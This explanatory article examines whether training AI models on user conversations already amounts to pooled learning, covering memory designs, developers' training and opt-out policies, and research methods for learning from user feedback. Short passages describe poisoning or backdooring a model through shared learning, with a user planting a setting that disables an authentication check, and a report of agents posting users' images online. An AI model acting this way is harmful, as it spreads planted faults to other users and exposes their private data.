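# Whether training new AI models on user conversations already amounts to pooled learning

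## What is a per-user memory rule meant to prevent?

A per-user memory rule is one possible limit on AI systems that change through use. It would let an assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude remember each person it serves but forbid it to carry what it learns from one person over to everyone else. The rule would conflict with an established practice, since AI developers already train new models on people's conversations with older ones. Whether this training does the same thing more slowly depends first on where these systems store what they learn.

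### Weights, context and stored memory

A language model consists mostly of numbers. *Teaching AI to learn*, an explanatory article published by Transformer in early 2026, describes them as weights on the connections between the model's artificial neurons, which set how strongly one neuron's activity influences another. The weights start out random. During training, the developer runs enormous amounts of text through the model and adjusts the weights a little at a time until the outputs become useful. A checkpoint is a saved state of the weights, which the developer can test and then release. Every copy of a model version runs on the same checkpoint, so millions of people may be using the same weights at once.

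A model's weights normally stay fixed after release, so a user's praise doesn't change them. The context does change during use. It is the text the model reads before each reply, including the conversation so far and any documents the user has attached. Context can hold a lot of text (two million tokens, the word fragments that models read, is about 25 novels), and models do improve within it. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025) describes drafting an essay with a model whose suggestions for the first four paragraphs were bad. Patel rewrote a paragraph and showed it to the model, and the next suggestions were good. The model lost what it had learned about Patel's style when the session ended.

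Products work around this forgetting with per-user memory. The system saves notes or past chats in a database and copies the relevant ones back into the context when the same person returns. It uses them only when serving that person. None of this memory is stored in the model's weights. Transformer compares such a system to the amnesiac hero of the film *Memento*, who tattoos clues on himself and can only check his notes.

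### One discovery under three arrangements

A programmer in Lyon, for example, is using a new software library, a package of ready-made code, and connections keep dropping. After an afternoon of trial and error, the programmer discovers that the library needs a setting its documentation doesn't mention, and tells the model. A week later, a programmer in Osaka who has never heard of the first runs into the same fault and asks the same model for help.

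With per-user memory, only the Lyon programmer benefits. The system saves a note and, from the next session on, can suggest the setting whenever that programmer works with the library. The copy serving the Osaka programmer can't read the note, so that programmer loses an afternoon too.

If the system has a live shared memory, a store that copies serving different users read and write while in use, the copy in Lyon can write the setting into the store and the copy in Osaka can look it up. The fix can reach everyone within minutes of its discovery, without any retraining to change the model's weights.

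Periodic retraining can also carry the lesson from Lyon to Osaka. The developer produces new weights at intervals from collected data, then releases them to all users. The Lyon conversation becomes part of the deployment data, which includes the conversations, corrections, ratings and other records produced when people use a released model. If the developer's data policy permits, the conversation may help train a successor model, a later version whose training can include conversations with an earlier one. If the successor learns the lesson, it will suggest the setting to anyone without consulting a note. Until then, the Osaka programmer gets no help from it. The time from a conversation to the release of a model trained on it is called the cadence. A new checkpoint must also pass a release gate, the tests and human decisions required before users receive it, whereas a note in a database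 can take effect without one.

Pooled learning is the general term for any process by which experience with some users changes how the system behaves towards others. It helps to write the dependence out. Let a reply to user *v* depend on the weights *w*, a shared store *s* (if there is one), that user's own stored memory *m(v)*, and the current conversation *c*:

reply to *v* = *f*(*w*, *s*, *m(v)*, *c*)

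Under per-user memory, what user *u* tells the system changes only *u*'s own memory, *m(u)*, so it doesn't affect the replies that another user, *v*, gets. With a live shared memory, *u* can change the shared memory *s*, and retraining on *u*'s conversations changes the model's weights *w*. Both *s* and *w* affect everyone's replies.

A model could also learn by updating weights that belong to a single user. In August 2026, Patel's *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning* distinguished between updating one user's weights and pooling those separate versions back into the main model. (Continual learning means that a model keeps learning after release.) Patel thinks pooling may be technically harder, but expects engineers to solve it. However, hardware runs efficiently only when thousands of requests share the same weights. By Patel's rough estimate, running a fully personal set for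 one individual might be more than 100 times less efficient. For ordinary users, per-user memory will therefore probably continue to consist of notes.

### The wording of existing proposals

There are many limits on self-improving AI, but they draw the line in a different place than a per-user memory rule does. The best-known wording comes from an International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) meeting of Western and Chinese scientists in Beijing in March 2024. Silicon UK's *AI Researchers In West, China Identify AI 'Red Lines'* lists Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Andrew Yao among the signatories. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) rules out any AI that can "copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance", which includes "creating new AI systems of similar or greater abilities".

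The statement concerns who approves and assists improvements, not memory or users. When a developer's staff gather conversations, run the training and sign off on the release, they supply both the approval and the assistance. A live shared memory is harder to classify. Engineers approved the store when they switched it on, but nobody approves individual entries, such as the one about the library setting. The statement leaves open whether approving a mechanism counts as approving each improvement it produces.

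The campaign group ControlAI takes a stricter line in *A Narrow Path*, a plan to prevent anyone from building superintelligence for 20 years. One of its safety conditions is "No AIs improving other AIs". When ControlAI posted its summary online, a reader objected that this condition would be either too unpopular to implement or too weak to be useful. ControlAI replied by pointing to its definition of "found systems", which limits the measure to AI systems produced by mathematical optimisation and exempts code that people write. Another reader asked whether that definition covers nearly every useful AI system, including ChatGPT, since developers use optimisation to find the weights. It seems to, so the condition could restrict a good deal of ordinary model development, depending on what counts as one AI "improving" another. The model in a chat writes part of the log, and it is unclear from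 the condition's wording whether training a successor on that log would count.

The proposals of 2026 are blunter. In the United States, Representative Ro Khanna planned a bill that would ban self-improving AI until federal safeguards exist, with criminal penalties, as Stan (2026) reported in *'Civilizational extinction risk'*. Senator Bernie Sanders's bill targets superintelligence. According to his office's *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act Release Summary*, it provides for an agency to monitor frontier systems "at all stages of the lifecycle" and for prison terms of up to 20 years. In Britain, the MP Alex Sobel introduced a private member's bill whose test, as quoted by the law firm Pinsent Masons, is whether an AI could "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective relevant human authorities". In AI Safety Connect's *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026), three civil-society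 groups called on governments to limit recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems that then do the same. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative*, which aims to work out thresholds for oversight, reports broad agreement that such systems need a new kind of oversight, "but no consensus on what that should look like".

None of this wording separates learning that stays with one user from learning that reaches all of them. Patel does separate them, but as a point of engineering, in an essay that opposes fixing safety rules now. The per-user memory rule is therefore a reconstruction. In plain terms it would run something like this:

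Under a per-user memory rule, a developer may let a deployed AI system store what it learns from a user and use it to serve that user, but may not let what it learns change how the system behaves towards anyone else.

The broad version of the rule forbids all pooled learning. A narrower version would forbid only some routes to it, most obviously the live shared memory, and would not cover retraining.

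### Slowing capability gains

Lawmakers could want such a rule for five reasons: to slow the growth of AI capabilities, to stop a fault from spreading to every copy of a model, to keep the model in use the same as the one that passed the tests, to keep users' information separate, or to stop a system from choosing its own changes. A rule worded to serve one of these purposes can easily fail to serve another.

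The most dramatic argument is about capabilities and comes from Patel's June 2025 essay. Patel argues that people become useful at a job mainly by building up context, examining their own failures and picking up small improvements as they practise. Models with fixed weights cannot do that. If developers removed this obstacle, copies of one model could work as bookkeepers, paralegals and video editors, each learning its job as a new employee would. Unlike human employees, the copies could "amalgamate their learnings", so that a single model would in effect be learning every job in the economy at once. Patel thinks such a model might quickly become a superintelligence in practice, even without further improvements to the underlying algorithms.

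A per-user memory rule would block the merging step in this argument. Each copy could still learn its own job, but no copy would inherit what the others learned. With present methods the rule would severely limit learning, because adjusting weights takes huge numbers of examples. In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* (June 2026), Patel pointed out that the products that already learn in use have all had to learn the same thing from millions of people. For instance, the autocomplete in the code editor Cursor learns which suggested edits users accept by drawing on more than 400 million requests a day, far more than one person's sessions could supply.

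How much the rule would slow things down depends on whether learning on the job is the bottleneck, and many people think Patel overrates it. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz replied that models stuck at essentially their existing level, with no continual learning, would still have "a transformational impact". Transformer quotes him along with Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI, who goes further and expects continued scaling to produce something indistinguishable from human learning. Patel fairly describes how this might work. If a new employee needs six months to become productive, perhaps a long enough context can hold those six months. A per-user memory rule would not restrict the use of existing models, further scaling or longer contexts.

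Patel answers that long contexts take too much computer memory to scale, and that notes are a poor way to pass on skill. Nobody learns the saxophone by reading instructions from earlier students who failed at it. The disagreement matters for the rule's design. If Patel is right about notes, a shared store of text does less for capabilities than merged weights would, and a rule that banned the store but permitted merging would block the less important route, at least for slowing capability gains. If Mowshowitz is right, the rule would do little to slow those gains whichever route it blocked.

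Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, commented beneath the 2025 essay that the forecast rise might not be so rapid if efficient learning turns out to need a lot of computation. Daniel Kokotajlo, who helped write the *AI 2027* scenario, pictured the merging happening gradually, with developers adding a round of training every week and eventually every day, on data that includes more and more real work. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, published six months after the essay, Patel (2025) no longer expected "runaway gains" for the first model to solve continual learning, and thought the human-level version might need another 5 to 10 years.

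The timetable shortened again in November 2026, for a different reason. Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, forecast superintelligence by 2030 through automated AI research, in which models speed up the invention of better models. Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, still holds that missing learning abilities make models less productive at work. But automated AI research takes place inside the laboratories and does not need customers' conversations. A per-user memory rule would not affect it, so the rule could at best only partly slow progress toward superintelligence.

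### Faults, tests, confidentiality and self-chosen changes

Suppose the programmer in Lyon is lying. The "setting" switches off the library's check on who is at the other end of a connection, and the programmer wants to get it into other people's programs. With per-user memory, the model repeats the lie only to that programmer. With a shared store or merged weights, the model also passes it on as advice to the user in Osaka. Patel raises this danger for models that combine what they learn from different users, asking how a developer can prevent someone from planting a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a chosen trigger sets off, in the base model. Patel knows of little research on keeping a model safe while its weights are constantly updated, since nearly all current techniques assume frozen weights.

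Transformer notes that enough updates, even from well-meaning users, would probably make a model forget its initial training. A per-user memory rule most directly serves to contain faults, though much would depend on how "user" is defined. A company with 10,000 employees on one account could count as one user or as 10,000.

Safety testing depends on the model staying the same after it is tested. At Davos in January 2026, the computer scientist Yejin Choi said that machine learning students are taught early never to mix training with testing. Models that keep learning after release do mix them, so earlier safety tests "may not be valid anymore", in words reported by Transformer. Patel makes the same point about regulation, arguing that a check before release means little if the base model changes every day based on millions of sessions.

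The rule would keep the shared part of the system as it was when tested, but not the whole system. A year of accumulated notes can change how a model treats one person, and no tester saw those notes. Patel draws the opposite lesson from the problem, arguing that it is unwise to lock in any safety regime because nobody knows what the technology will look like in a year, and that a government that wants evaluations should inspect developers monthly or quarterly.

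Sharing a lesson can breach confidentiality even when the lesson is true and useful. It is harmless for others to know the library setting, but the same conversation may include the name of the unreleased product that the Lyon programmer was building, which is not harmless to share. Patel values deployment data because working models gain access to the unwritten knowledge of the organisations that use them, and an organisation might refuse to share the data for the same reason. Patel expects developers to push for it by subsidising customers who let the model train on their sessions or by withholding the best models from those who won't. A broad per-user memory rule would prevent such deals. It would also forbid more than confidentiality requires, since the fact about the setting could be shared in Osaka without any trace of who found it.

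The purpose closest to the Beijing wording is to stop a system from choosing its own changes. This purpose concerns who decides what the system learns, and it has the least to do with users. A model that selects which notes to write into a shared store determines, to a small degree, what all its copies will do next. In retraining, people still choose much of what the model learns. Bing Liu, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois Chicago, told Transformer that existing methods all rely on humans to feed the model neatly packaged data. A system capable of human-level learning would have to gather its own training data from new experiences and work out what problem it was trying to solve. A per-user memory rule would restrict such a system only when its changes carried over from one user to another. A system that rewrote itself without limit for a single customer, such as a defence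 ministry, would comply.

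## Whose conversations are used to train new models?

Retraining can pool only the conversations developers collect, which can depend on the user's account type and settings. If the programmer in Lyon used a personal ChatGPT account and never changed its settings, OpenAI may train on the conversation about the dropped connections. If the programmer used an employer's business account, OpenAI doesn't train on the conversation by default.

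The terms apply to many people. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (September 2026) gives 1.2 billion weekly users, and PPC Land reported in October 2026 that Google's Gemini app had passed 1 billion monthly users. Both figures include some users who have opted out or whose terms exclude them from training.

### Consumer accounts

Most of the large developers now train on consumers' conversations unless the consumer opts out. OpenAI's *Data controls in ChatGPT* explains that the "Improve the model for everyone" setting is on by default for the Free, Plus and Pro plans, so paying for a subscription doesn't exclude a person's conversations from training. Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* describes an equivalent setting, Keep Activity, which saves a person's chats with Gemini and lets Google use them to train its models. It is on by default for users aged 18 or over. Audio recordings, videos and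 shared screens from Gemini's live mode have a separate setting, which is off by default.

Microsoft trains on conversations with the consumer version of its Copilot assistant, including voice and uploaded files, unless the user has opted out. It leaves out people under 18, people who haven't signed in, and everyone in Brazil, mainland China, Israel, Nigeria, South Korea and Vietnam.

GitHub, Microsoft's code-hosting company, followed in 2026. It announced in *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service* (2026) that from April 24 it would train on data from the Free, Pro and Pro+ plans of GitHub Copilot, its coding assistant, unless users opted out. The change doesn't affect students and teachers who get the Pro plan free, according to heise online's *Only with opt-out* (2026). For someone like the Lyon programmer, these terms may matter more than a chatbot's. GitHub may collect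 the suggestions a user accepts or modifies, the code around the cursor, file names and how the person moves around a project. The missing library setting could turn up in that record even if the programmer never explained it to anyone. GitHub doesn't train on stored private code, but it may train on private code that Copilot processes while its owner is working.

Anthropic came to this practice later. Axios' *What Anthropic's AI knows about you* (2024) reported that in December 2024 the company still trained on customers' data only if they opted in. In *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025), Anthropic asked everyone on the Free, Pro and Max plans to choose whether to allow it. Existing users had until October 8, 2025 to decide, and after that they had to make a selection to keep using Claude. Anthropic describes this as giving users a choice. Wheeler's *Claude.ai switches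 to opt-out consent model for personal data usage* (2025), written for the Open Terms Archive, which tracks changes in companies' terms, describes it as a move from opt-in to opt-out, because Anthropic may use the data unless the user disables the setting. The two descriptions are compatible, since Anthropic asked users to decide and also changed what happens if they leave the setting alone. Anthropic's *Updates to our Privacy Policy* shows that the choice remained after the July 2026 revision.

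The information Meta says it uses to develop its AI includes public posts on Instagram and Facebook and people's interactions with its AI features. PolitiFact reported in November 2025 that Meta doesn't train on private messages, but that people who post publicly had no way to opt out. Europeans were an exception. When Meta began training on EU adults' public posts and their conversations with Meta AI in 2025, it sent them notifications with a link to an objection form, according to BGR.

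SpaceX Super Intelligence (SpaceXSI) now issues the terms for Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI developed. It issued the current version of its *Terms of Service* on October 27, 2026. ConductAtlas, an archive of companies' terms, quotes an xAI clause that lets logged-in users choose whether their content is used to train models. People who use Grok without logging in may have less say, since ConductAtlas found that an earlier version of the terms included full rights to train on logged-out sessions and did not describe an opt-out. Microsoft, by contrast, does not train on logged-out users' conversations. In July 2024, the social network X quietly turned on a setting that let it train Grok on all users' posts and their exchanges with the chatbot, and at first people could turn it off only on the website, as MacRumors reported in *X Training Grok AI On Tweets Without Notifying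 Users* (2024).

### The limits of an opt-out

Opting out mostly affects future chats, and developers differ in how they treat the chats they already hold. Anthropic has the most generous policy of the four developers compared below. Turning training off also keeps stored chats out of later training runs, though Anthropic's *How do I change my model improvement privacy settings?* adds that runs already under way and finished models still include them. Microsoft's opt-out covered "past, present, and future" data in late 2024, according to Axios' *What Microsoft's AI knows about you* (2024), but it has since narrowed to future conversations. In an earlier version of its FAQ, Microsoft also promised never to train its Copilot models on uploaded files, whatever the user's settings. Under the current FAQ, it treats files like any other part of a conversation.

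| Developer | How long it keeps chats if the user allows training | How long it keeps chats if the user declines | Chats from before the user declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Until the user deletes them | Until the user deletes them | The opt-out covers new conversations |
| Anthropic | Up to five years | 30 days | Anthropic leaves them out of future training runs |
| Google | 18 months, unless the user changes the period | 72 hours | The setting covers future chats, and the user can delete older ones |
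| Microsoft | 18 months | 18 months | The opt-out covers future conversations |

If Google's reviewers have read a chat, the company keeps it for up to three years, even if the user deletes it. OpenAI says it removes deleted chats within 30 days unless it has already de-identified them and separated them from the account, or has to keep them for security or legal reasons. Anthropic's five-year period applies to copies in its training pipelines, and *How long do you store my data?* states that the company has removed identifying details from them. Over five years, one conversation could be used to train several successor models.

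Pressing a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button can override a user's opt-out. OpenAI may then train on the entire conversation. Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* describes a similar policy, with storage for up to five years. Google collects the feedback together with the last 24 hours of the user's chats, including any files in them. If the Lyon programmer had opted out but given the model's first useless suggestion a thumbs-down, the conversation, including the fix, could still have been used for training.

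Safety work is another exception. When Anthropic's automated systems flag a conversation, the company may use it to train the models that enforce its usage policy, whatever training setting the user chose. OpenAI runs Trusted Access programmes, such as Daybreak Blue, for people who do sensitive work. Even when the training setting is off, it may use content from Daybreak sessions on a personal account to improve its models, in order to strengthen safeguards against cyberattacks. These uses count as pooled learning too, because a filter trained on one person's flagged conversation changes what the system will do for someone else. A broad per-user memory rule would also forbid them, which lawmakers who want developers to catch misuse would presumably not intend.

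Google's Gemini settings also don't control whether the company turns chats into anonymised data and uses that data to improve its services.

### Memory without training

Some users can already get something close to one half of a per-user memory rule. OpenAI has separate settings for memory and training, and Copilot users can opt out of training while Microsoft's assistant still remembers personal details. With memory on and training off, the system learns from a user for that user's own benefit, and nothing from the user goes into the next model apart from feedback and the other exceptions.

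Google ties memory more closely to permission for training. With Keep Activity off, new chats don't appear in the saved activity that Gemini uses to draw on past conversations. The user also loses Gemini's connections to Gmail, Google Docs, Google Drive, Google Maps and several other services. Saved instructions still work, but someone who wants an assistant that remembers last month's conversations and can search their email has to leave Keep Activity on, which permits training.

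No opt-out provides the other half of the per-user memory rule, which would keep a user's replies from depending on other people's conversations. A Copilot user in Seoul contributes nothing to training, because Microsoft excludes South Korea, but the replies still come from a model that Microsoft trained on other people's conversations. In the notation of the previous section, opting out stops user *u* from changing the weights *w*, but *u*'s replies still depend on *w* and so on everyone whose conversations were used to train it. The rule would limit what the developer may do with anything the system learns from any user, including those who don't mind.

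### Business customers

Business data, by contrast, is excluded from training by default. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* (version of March 13, 2026) says that the company doesn't train on data from business products unless the organisation opts in. This includes data from the API, which other companies use to build products on OpenAI's models. Anthropic likewise excludes data from its API and its products for companies, governments and schools, including when customers use Claude through Amazon's or Google's cloud services. However, Anthropic may train on these customers' sessions if they join its Development Partner Program, and on anything they send in as feedback.

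Microsoft excludes people who sign in with an organisation's account. It also excludes conversations inside Word, Excel and its other Microsoft 365 apps, even on personal and family subscriptions. GitHub leaves out its Business and Enterprise plans and any code repository that an enterprise owns. At Google, an organisation's administrator controls the activity settings for work and school accounts, and different data terms may apply.

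Patel's scenario is a single model that learns every job at once, but the richest record of people doing those jobs is probably in the accounts that developers exclude from training by default. The exclusion doesn't keep out all work conversations, because plenty of work also goes through personal accounts, as the Lyon programmer's did in the first case. Still, retraining on the present terms pools the experience of consumers much more than that of firms. If Patel is right that developers will offer firms discounts in return for their data, developers would train on more of it than they do now.

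### Permission and proof

A study led by Jennifer King found that six leading US companies feed user inputs back into their models, according to an article published by Stanford's Center for Internet and Society. The researchers relied on the companies' privacy policies. Like terms of service, these are weaker evidence than they look, because they establish only what a company may do. Lawyers have good reason to draft them broadly, and a company may seldom exercise a right that its policy reserves.

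There is better evidence than that for several companies. OpenAI says that ChatGPT "improves by further training on the conversations people have with it" unless they opt out. Microsoft and Meta also say they train on user interactions. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, the safety and background document it published with those models in May 2025, listed data from users who had opted in among the training sources. So some Claude users' data went into new models even before the default changed. The evidence for Grok is weaker. The clause about user choice shows that xAI has permission to train on conversations, and xAI's account of Grok's initial training mentions mainly public information, which neither confirms nor rules out later training on conversations.

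GitHub comes closest to showing an effect. Its first Copilot models learned from public code and hand-written samples. Over the year before its announcement, it added interaction data from Microsoft employees. It reports "meaningful improvements", including that users accepted the model's suggestions more often in multiple programming languages. This is pooled learning through retraining, with a measured result. But GitHub doesn't give the size of the gain, and employees of a software company may be unusually good people to learn from. The result makes it plausible that training on millions of ordinary users' sessions would also help, but doesn't show how much.

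### Disclosure laws and missing numbers

The documents cover permission in more detail than use, partly because of the law. Axios noted in 2024 that privacy laws required AI companies to explain how they used their customers' data, but generally nothing required them to disclose where their training data came from. Two newer laws narrow this gap. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. In the user data section of the European Commission's template for this summary, developers state whether they trained on people's interactions with the model or with their other products, and describe those products in general terms. California's AB 2013, in force since January 2026, requires a public summary of the datasets behind a generative AI system, including their sources, their rough size and whether they contain personal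 information.

Both laws can establish that a developer used conversations, but neither requires the figures that would show how much pooling takes place. The EU template requires a yes or no answer about user data and a description. It doesn't require the proportion of training data that came from users. AB 2013 accepts general ranges for size and a broad account of sources. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* shows how little a broad account may reveal. It names three sources of training information: the public internet, material from partners, and information that "our users, human trainers, and researchers provide or generate". The third category combines users' chats with exercises written by paid experts.

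The developers' terms and help pages don't give the share of users who opt out. That share doesn't much affect whether pooling happens at all, because even if nine in ten of OpenAI's weekly users opted out, 120 million would remain, before subtracting those on business accounts. It matters more for whose habits the next model picks up, since people who look for a privacy setting probably differ from people who don't.

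The more important unknown is how much of each model's training data comes from conversations. A developer might train a new model partly on user chats, use them only to adjust its tone, or use them to find topics the current model handles badly. The phrase "improve our models" could describe any of these. Even a published percentage would be hard to interpret. OpenAI increasingly trains on synthetic data, which its own models generate, and says it may use existing information to produce that data. If that information includes user conversations, a count of logged chats would understate what users contributed.

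## How does a conversation change the next model?

Training makes some of a model's outputs more likely and others less likely, but a raw conversation doesn't show which outputs those should be. Before the programmer in Lyon can influence a successor model, the developer has to store the conversation, check that it's allowed to use it, remove personal details, decide whether the conversation contains anything worth learning, and turn it into a training signal.

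### From a log to a training example

Researchers usually cut a stored conversation into smaller units. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, use units with three parts: the conversation up to the user's latest request (*x*), the model's reply (*y*) and the user's next message (*o*). For example, the Lyon programmer's complaint would be *x*. If the model first suggested a longer timeout, which didn't help, that advice would be *y*, and the programmer's later message about the missing setting would be *o*.

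The developer then discards conversations that the user's account type or settings exclude. OpenAI's diagram of its pipeline (2025) shows that the company separates the remaining conversations from users' accounts, removes duplicate text from its training data and masks personal details. It masks them with a model called Privacy Filter. OpenAI publicly released a version of the model on April 22, 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Releases Privacy Filter Model to Redact Personal Data* (2026), and uses a fine-tuned version (one it has trained further) in its own work.

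Privacy Filter is a small model with 1.5 billion weights, of which 50 million are active at a time. It labels every token in a passage in one pass, rather than generating text, and marks the stretches that belong to one of eight categories: private names, addresses, email addresses, phone numbers, web addresses and dates, plus account numbers and secrets such as passwords. Software can then replace each stretch with the name of its category. In OpenAI's example, an email about a product launch loses both people's names, the launch date, a file number, an email address and a phone number, but the reader can still tell that a launch is planned.

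In the Lyon conversation, the filter should remove the programmer's name and any password pasted with the code. The unreleased product's name fits none of the eight categories, so it would probably stay. The library setting would stay too, as the developer would want.

On a standard benchmark, Privacy Filter found 98.04% of the personal details, a rate at which about 20 of every 1,000 get through. Of what it masked, 94.04% was personal, or 96.79% after OpenAI corrected labelling errors in the benchmark. OpenAI warns that the model can miss unusual identifiers and is "not an anonymization tool". *OpenAI says its rogue agents posted 53 ChatGPT users' images online* (Constantin, 2026) describes images from accounts that allowed training. OpenAI could no longer link the images to their owners, but it still had them, and its agents posted them to image-hosting sites. Three people familiar with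 OpenAI's practices told Reuters that anonymised data may still contain personal details.

The next step is selection, since many conversations contain little to learn from. Much of the research uses WildChat, a public collection of more than a million conversations with ChatGPT. WildFeedback, a curated subset, keeps roughly 3% of them, mostly ones in which the user complained, corrected the model or asked for a revision. At a company, people may select some of the conversations. OpenAI's *Data usage for consumer services FAQ* allows authorised staff to look at users' content to improve its models, unless the user has opted out.

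### Imitation, ratings, replies and test questions

A developer can use the selected conversations in at least four ways. The simplest is imitation, in which training makes each word of a logged answer more likely, given the conversation before it. This works only if the answers are good. Kleine Buening and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, to imitate the logged answers in WildFeedback. Its score on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test in which a judge model compares models' answers to the same instructions, fell from 37.9% to 18.9%. On MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, it fell from 58.1% to 51.2%. Older models had written some of the logged answers, and users had expressed dissatisfaction in more than half of the conversations. Imitating the whole Lyon conversation would likewise teach a model the useless timeout advice along with the fix.

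Ratings give some indication of which answers to copy, though developers can't tell from a thumbs-down what was wrong with an answer. Developers can use ratings to train a reward model, a second model that predicts how people would rate an answer, and then adjust the main model towards answers that score well. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. OpenAI includes feedback from employees, paid trainers and users whose settings allow it. Cursor trains its autocomplete on accepted and rejected edits, which work as implicit ratings.

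A user's next message often contains feedback on the model's answer. In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) used a language model to sort the user messages in WildChat. About 27% opened a conversation and 40% made a new request. Another 26.5% retried a request with feedback, such as a correction or clarification, nearly 5% retried without feedback, and 1.25% expressed praise or satisfaction. Retries with feedback outnumbered praise by about 21 to one, and they made up 83% of user messages after the fifth turn.

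Finally, a developer can learn from conversations without training on them. It might notice that many people ask about dropped connections and get bad answers, then pay experts to write exercises on the subject. Synthetic prompts like those OpenAI generates could serve the same purpose. Conversations can also become test questions. Jin and colleagues held back the last five conversations of each of 100 WildChat users and tested their models on the requests in those conversations. If a developer uses such a test to choose which checkpoint to release, this is still pooled learning, because those users affect what everyone gets even though their words never enter the training data.

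Developers mostly haven't published how they train models on conversations, so outsiders have had to guess. In June 2023 the programmer Simon Willison wrote that he had initially assumed OpenAI looked for trends in people's questions or used their ratings, rather than training on everything they typed. The methods below come from research papers, some with authors at Meta, TikTok or Tencent, but the papers don't show that those companies' products use them.

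### Turning a correction into new weights

Jin and colleagues developed two methods, which they call Reinforcement Learning from Human Interaction. The first, *user-guided rewrites*, gives the model its unsatisfactory answer and the user's follow-up, and has it write a better answer. This produces a pair: the rewrite, *y⁺*, and the original, *y⁻*. Training then makes the rewrite more likely relative to the original, using a technique called direct preference optimisation (DPO). For each pair, it tries to increase this quantity:

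log σ( β × [ log( π(*y⁺*) / π₀(*y⁺*) ) − log( π(*y⁻*) / π₀(*y⁻*) ) ] )

Here π(*y*) is the probability that the model being trained gives answer *y*, and π₀(*y*) is the probability that a frozen copy gives it. Both depend on the conversation so far and on a *persona*, a short summary of the user's preferences that a language model writes from their past chats. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how sharply the preference counts.

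At the start the two models are identical, so both ratios are 1, both logarithms are 0, and σ gives 0.5. If β were 0.1, doubling the probability of the rewrite and halving that of the original would raise σ to about 0.53. The training program calculates which direction to move each weight to increase this value, then moves it slightly that way. It repeats this for pairs from many users, adjusting the same weights each time.

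In the Lyon case, *y⁻* is the timeout advice. The model reads the programmer's follow-up and writes *y⁺*, which recommends the missing setting. A reward model scores both, and the method discards *y⁺* if it scores lower than *y⁻*. Training then makes *y⁺* more likely as an answer to *x*, the request the programmer made before discovering the setting. Because the Osaka programmer's request resembles *x*, the successor can recommend the setting without seeing the follow-up. One pair may not be enough to teach the model an obscure fact. The reward model also cannot test the setting, so a confident but false report could pass the same check.

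The second method, *user-based rewards*, is for requests that have no useful follow-up. The model generates 64 answers, and a reward model scores each one on its quality and how well it suits the user's persona. The highest- and lowest-scoring answers become *y⁺* and *y⁻*. This can teach a model to give clearer answers, but it could only teach the library setting if one of the 64 answers happened to include it.

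Kleine Buening and colleagues do without both the rewrite and the reward model. They give the model the original request again, along with the user's later message as a hint, and measure how this changes the probability of each token *yᵢ* in the original answer:

score of *yᵢ* = log π(*yᵢ* | *x*, *o*, earlier tokens) − log π(*yᵢ* | *x*, earlier tokens)

Training makes a token more likely if its score is positive and less likely if it is negative. In the paper's example, a user asks whether water is wet and wants only YES or NO. The model answers YES but adds that water is wet, and the user complains. When the model is given the complaint as a hint, the extra words become less likely, so training suppresses them and keeps the YES. If the next message is unrelated, such as a request to multiply 27 by 4 after a draft email, the scores stay close to zero and the weights hardly change.

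The full objective compares the probabilities of all possible tokens at each position:

loss = Σᵢ KL( π(· | *x*, earlier tokens) ‖ π(· | *x*, *o*, earlier tokens) )

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. Each update holds the second set fixed and moves the first towards it, so the model learns to answer as if it had the hint. For the Lyon conversation, this would directly make the name of the setting more likely. But the experiments used an estimate that takes less compute and scores only one token at each position. A model that hasn't learned about the setting would almost never produce its name as that token, so the estimate would mainly make the timeout advice less likely. The full calculation could therefore teach the model the fix, while the estimate could teach it little more than to avoid the usual answer.

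### Which lessons should everyone get?

Not every correction should change the answers other people get. In another example from Kleine Buening and colleagues, a user asks the model to rewrite a friendly work email in a formal tone. Words such as "Hey" and "Quick" get strongly negative scores, and the model learns to write more formally. This is personalisation if the weights belong to that user alone, but the same method may make a stranger's emails stiffer too if everyone shares the weights.

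Li, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Different Feedback, Different Updates*, try to separate such cases before training. They split each follow-up into parts and compare each part with the original request. Let *V*(*x*) be the set of all answers that fully satisfy request *x*, and *V*(*x*; *c*) those that also satisfy comment *c*:

- If *V*(*x*; *c*) = *V*(*x*), every good answer already has to satisfy the comment. This is a *Fix*, such as a factual correction.
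- If *V*(*x*; *c*) is a smaller set but not empty, the comment chooses among good answers. This is a *Spec*, such as a request for an analogy from the kitchen.
- Comments that are vague, contradictory or about something else are *Null*, and the model learns nothing from them.

The missing library setting would be a Fix, because no answer solves the problem without it. A request for less jargon would be a Spec, and a request for help with a different program would be Null. When the researchers used Qwen3-8B to sort the parts of feedback from real conversations, it labelled 19% Fix, 43% Spec and 38% Null. Only the Fix parts belonged in the model's default behaviour.

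The method, called SLIFT, then trains two adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that change how a model behaves while its main weights stay frozen. The Generalist is trained only on Fixes, using a version of the hindsight method above with a second term that penalises drifting from the model's earlier behaviour. The Specialist takes each new request and the Generalist's answer, then either keeps the answer or suggests a refinement like those earlier users asked for. Both adapters serve everyone, so even the lessons from Specs are pooled. Training a single adapter on Fixes and Specs together lowered the average score of Ministral3-14B, the larger of the two models tested, from 53.2 to 51.1 on MemoryBench, a benchmark of learning from feedback logs.

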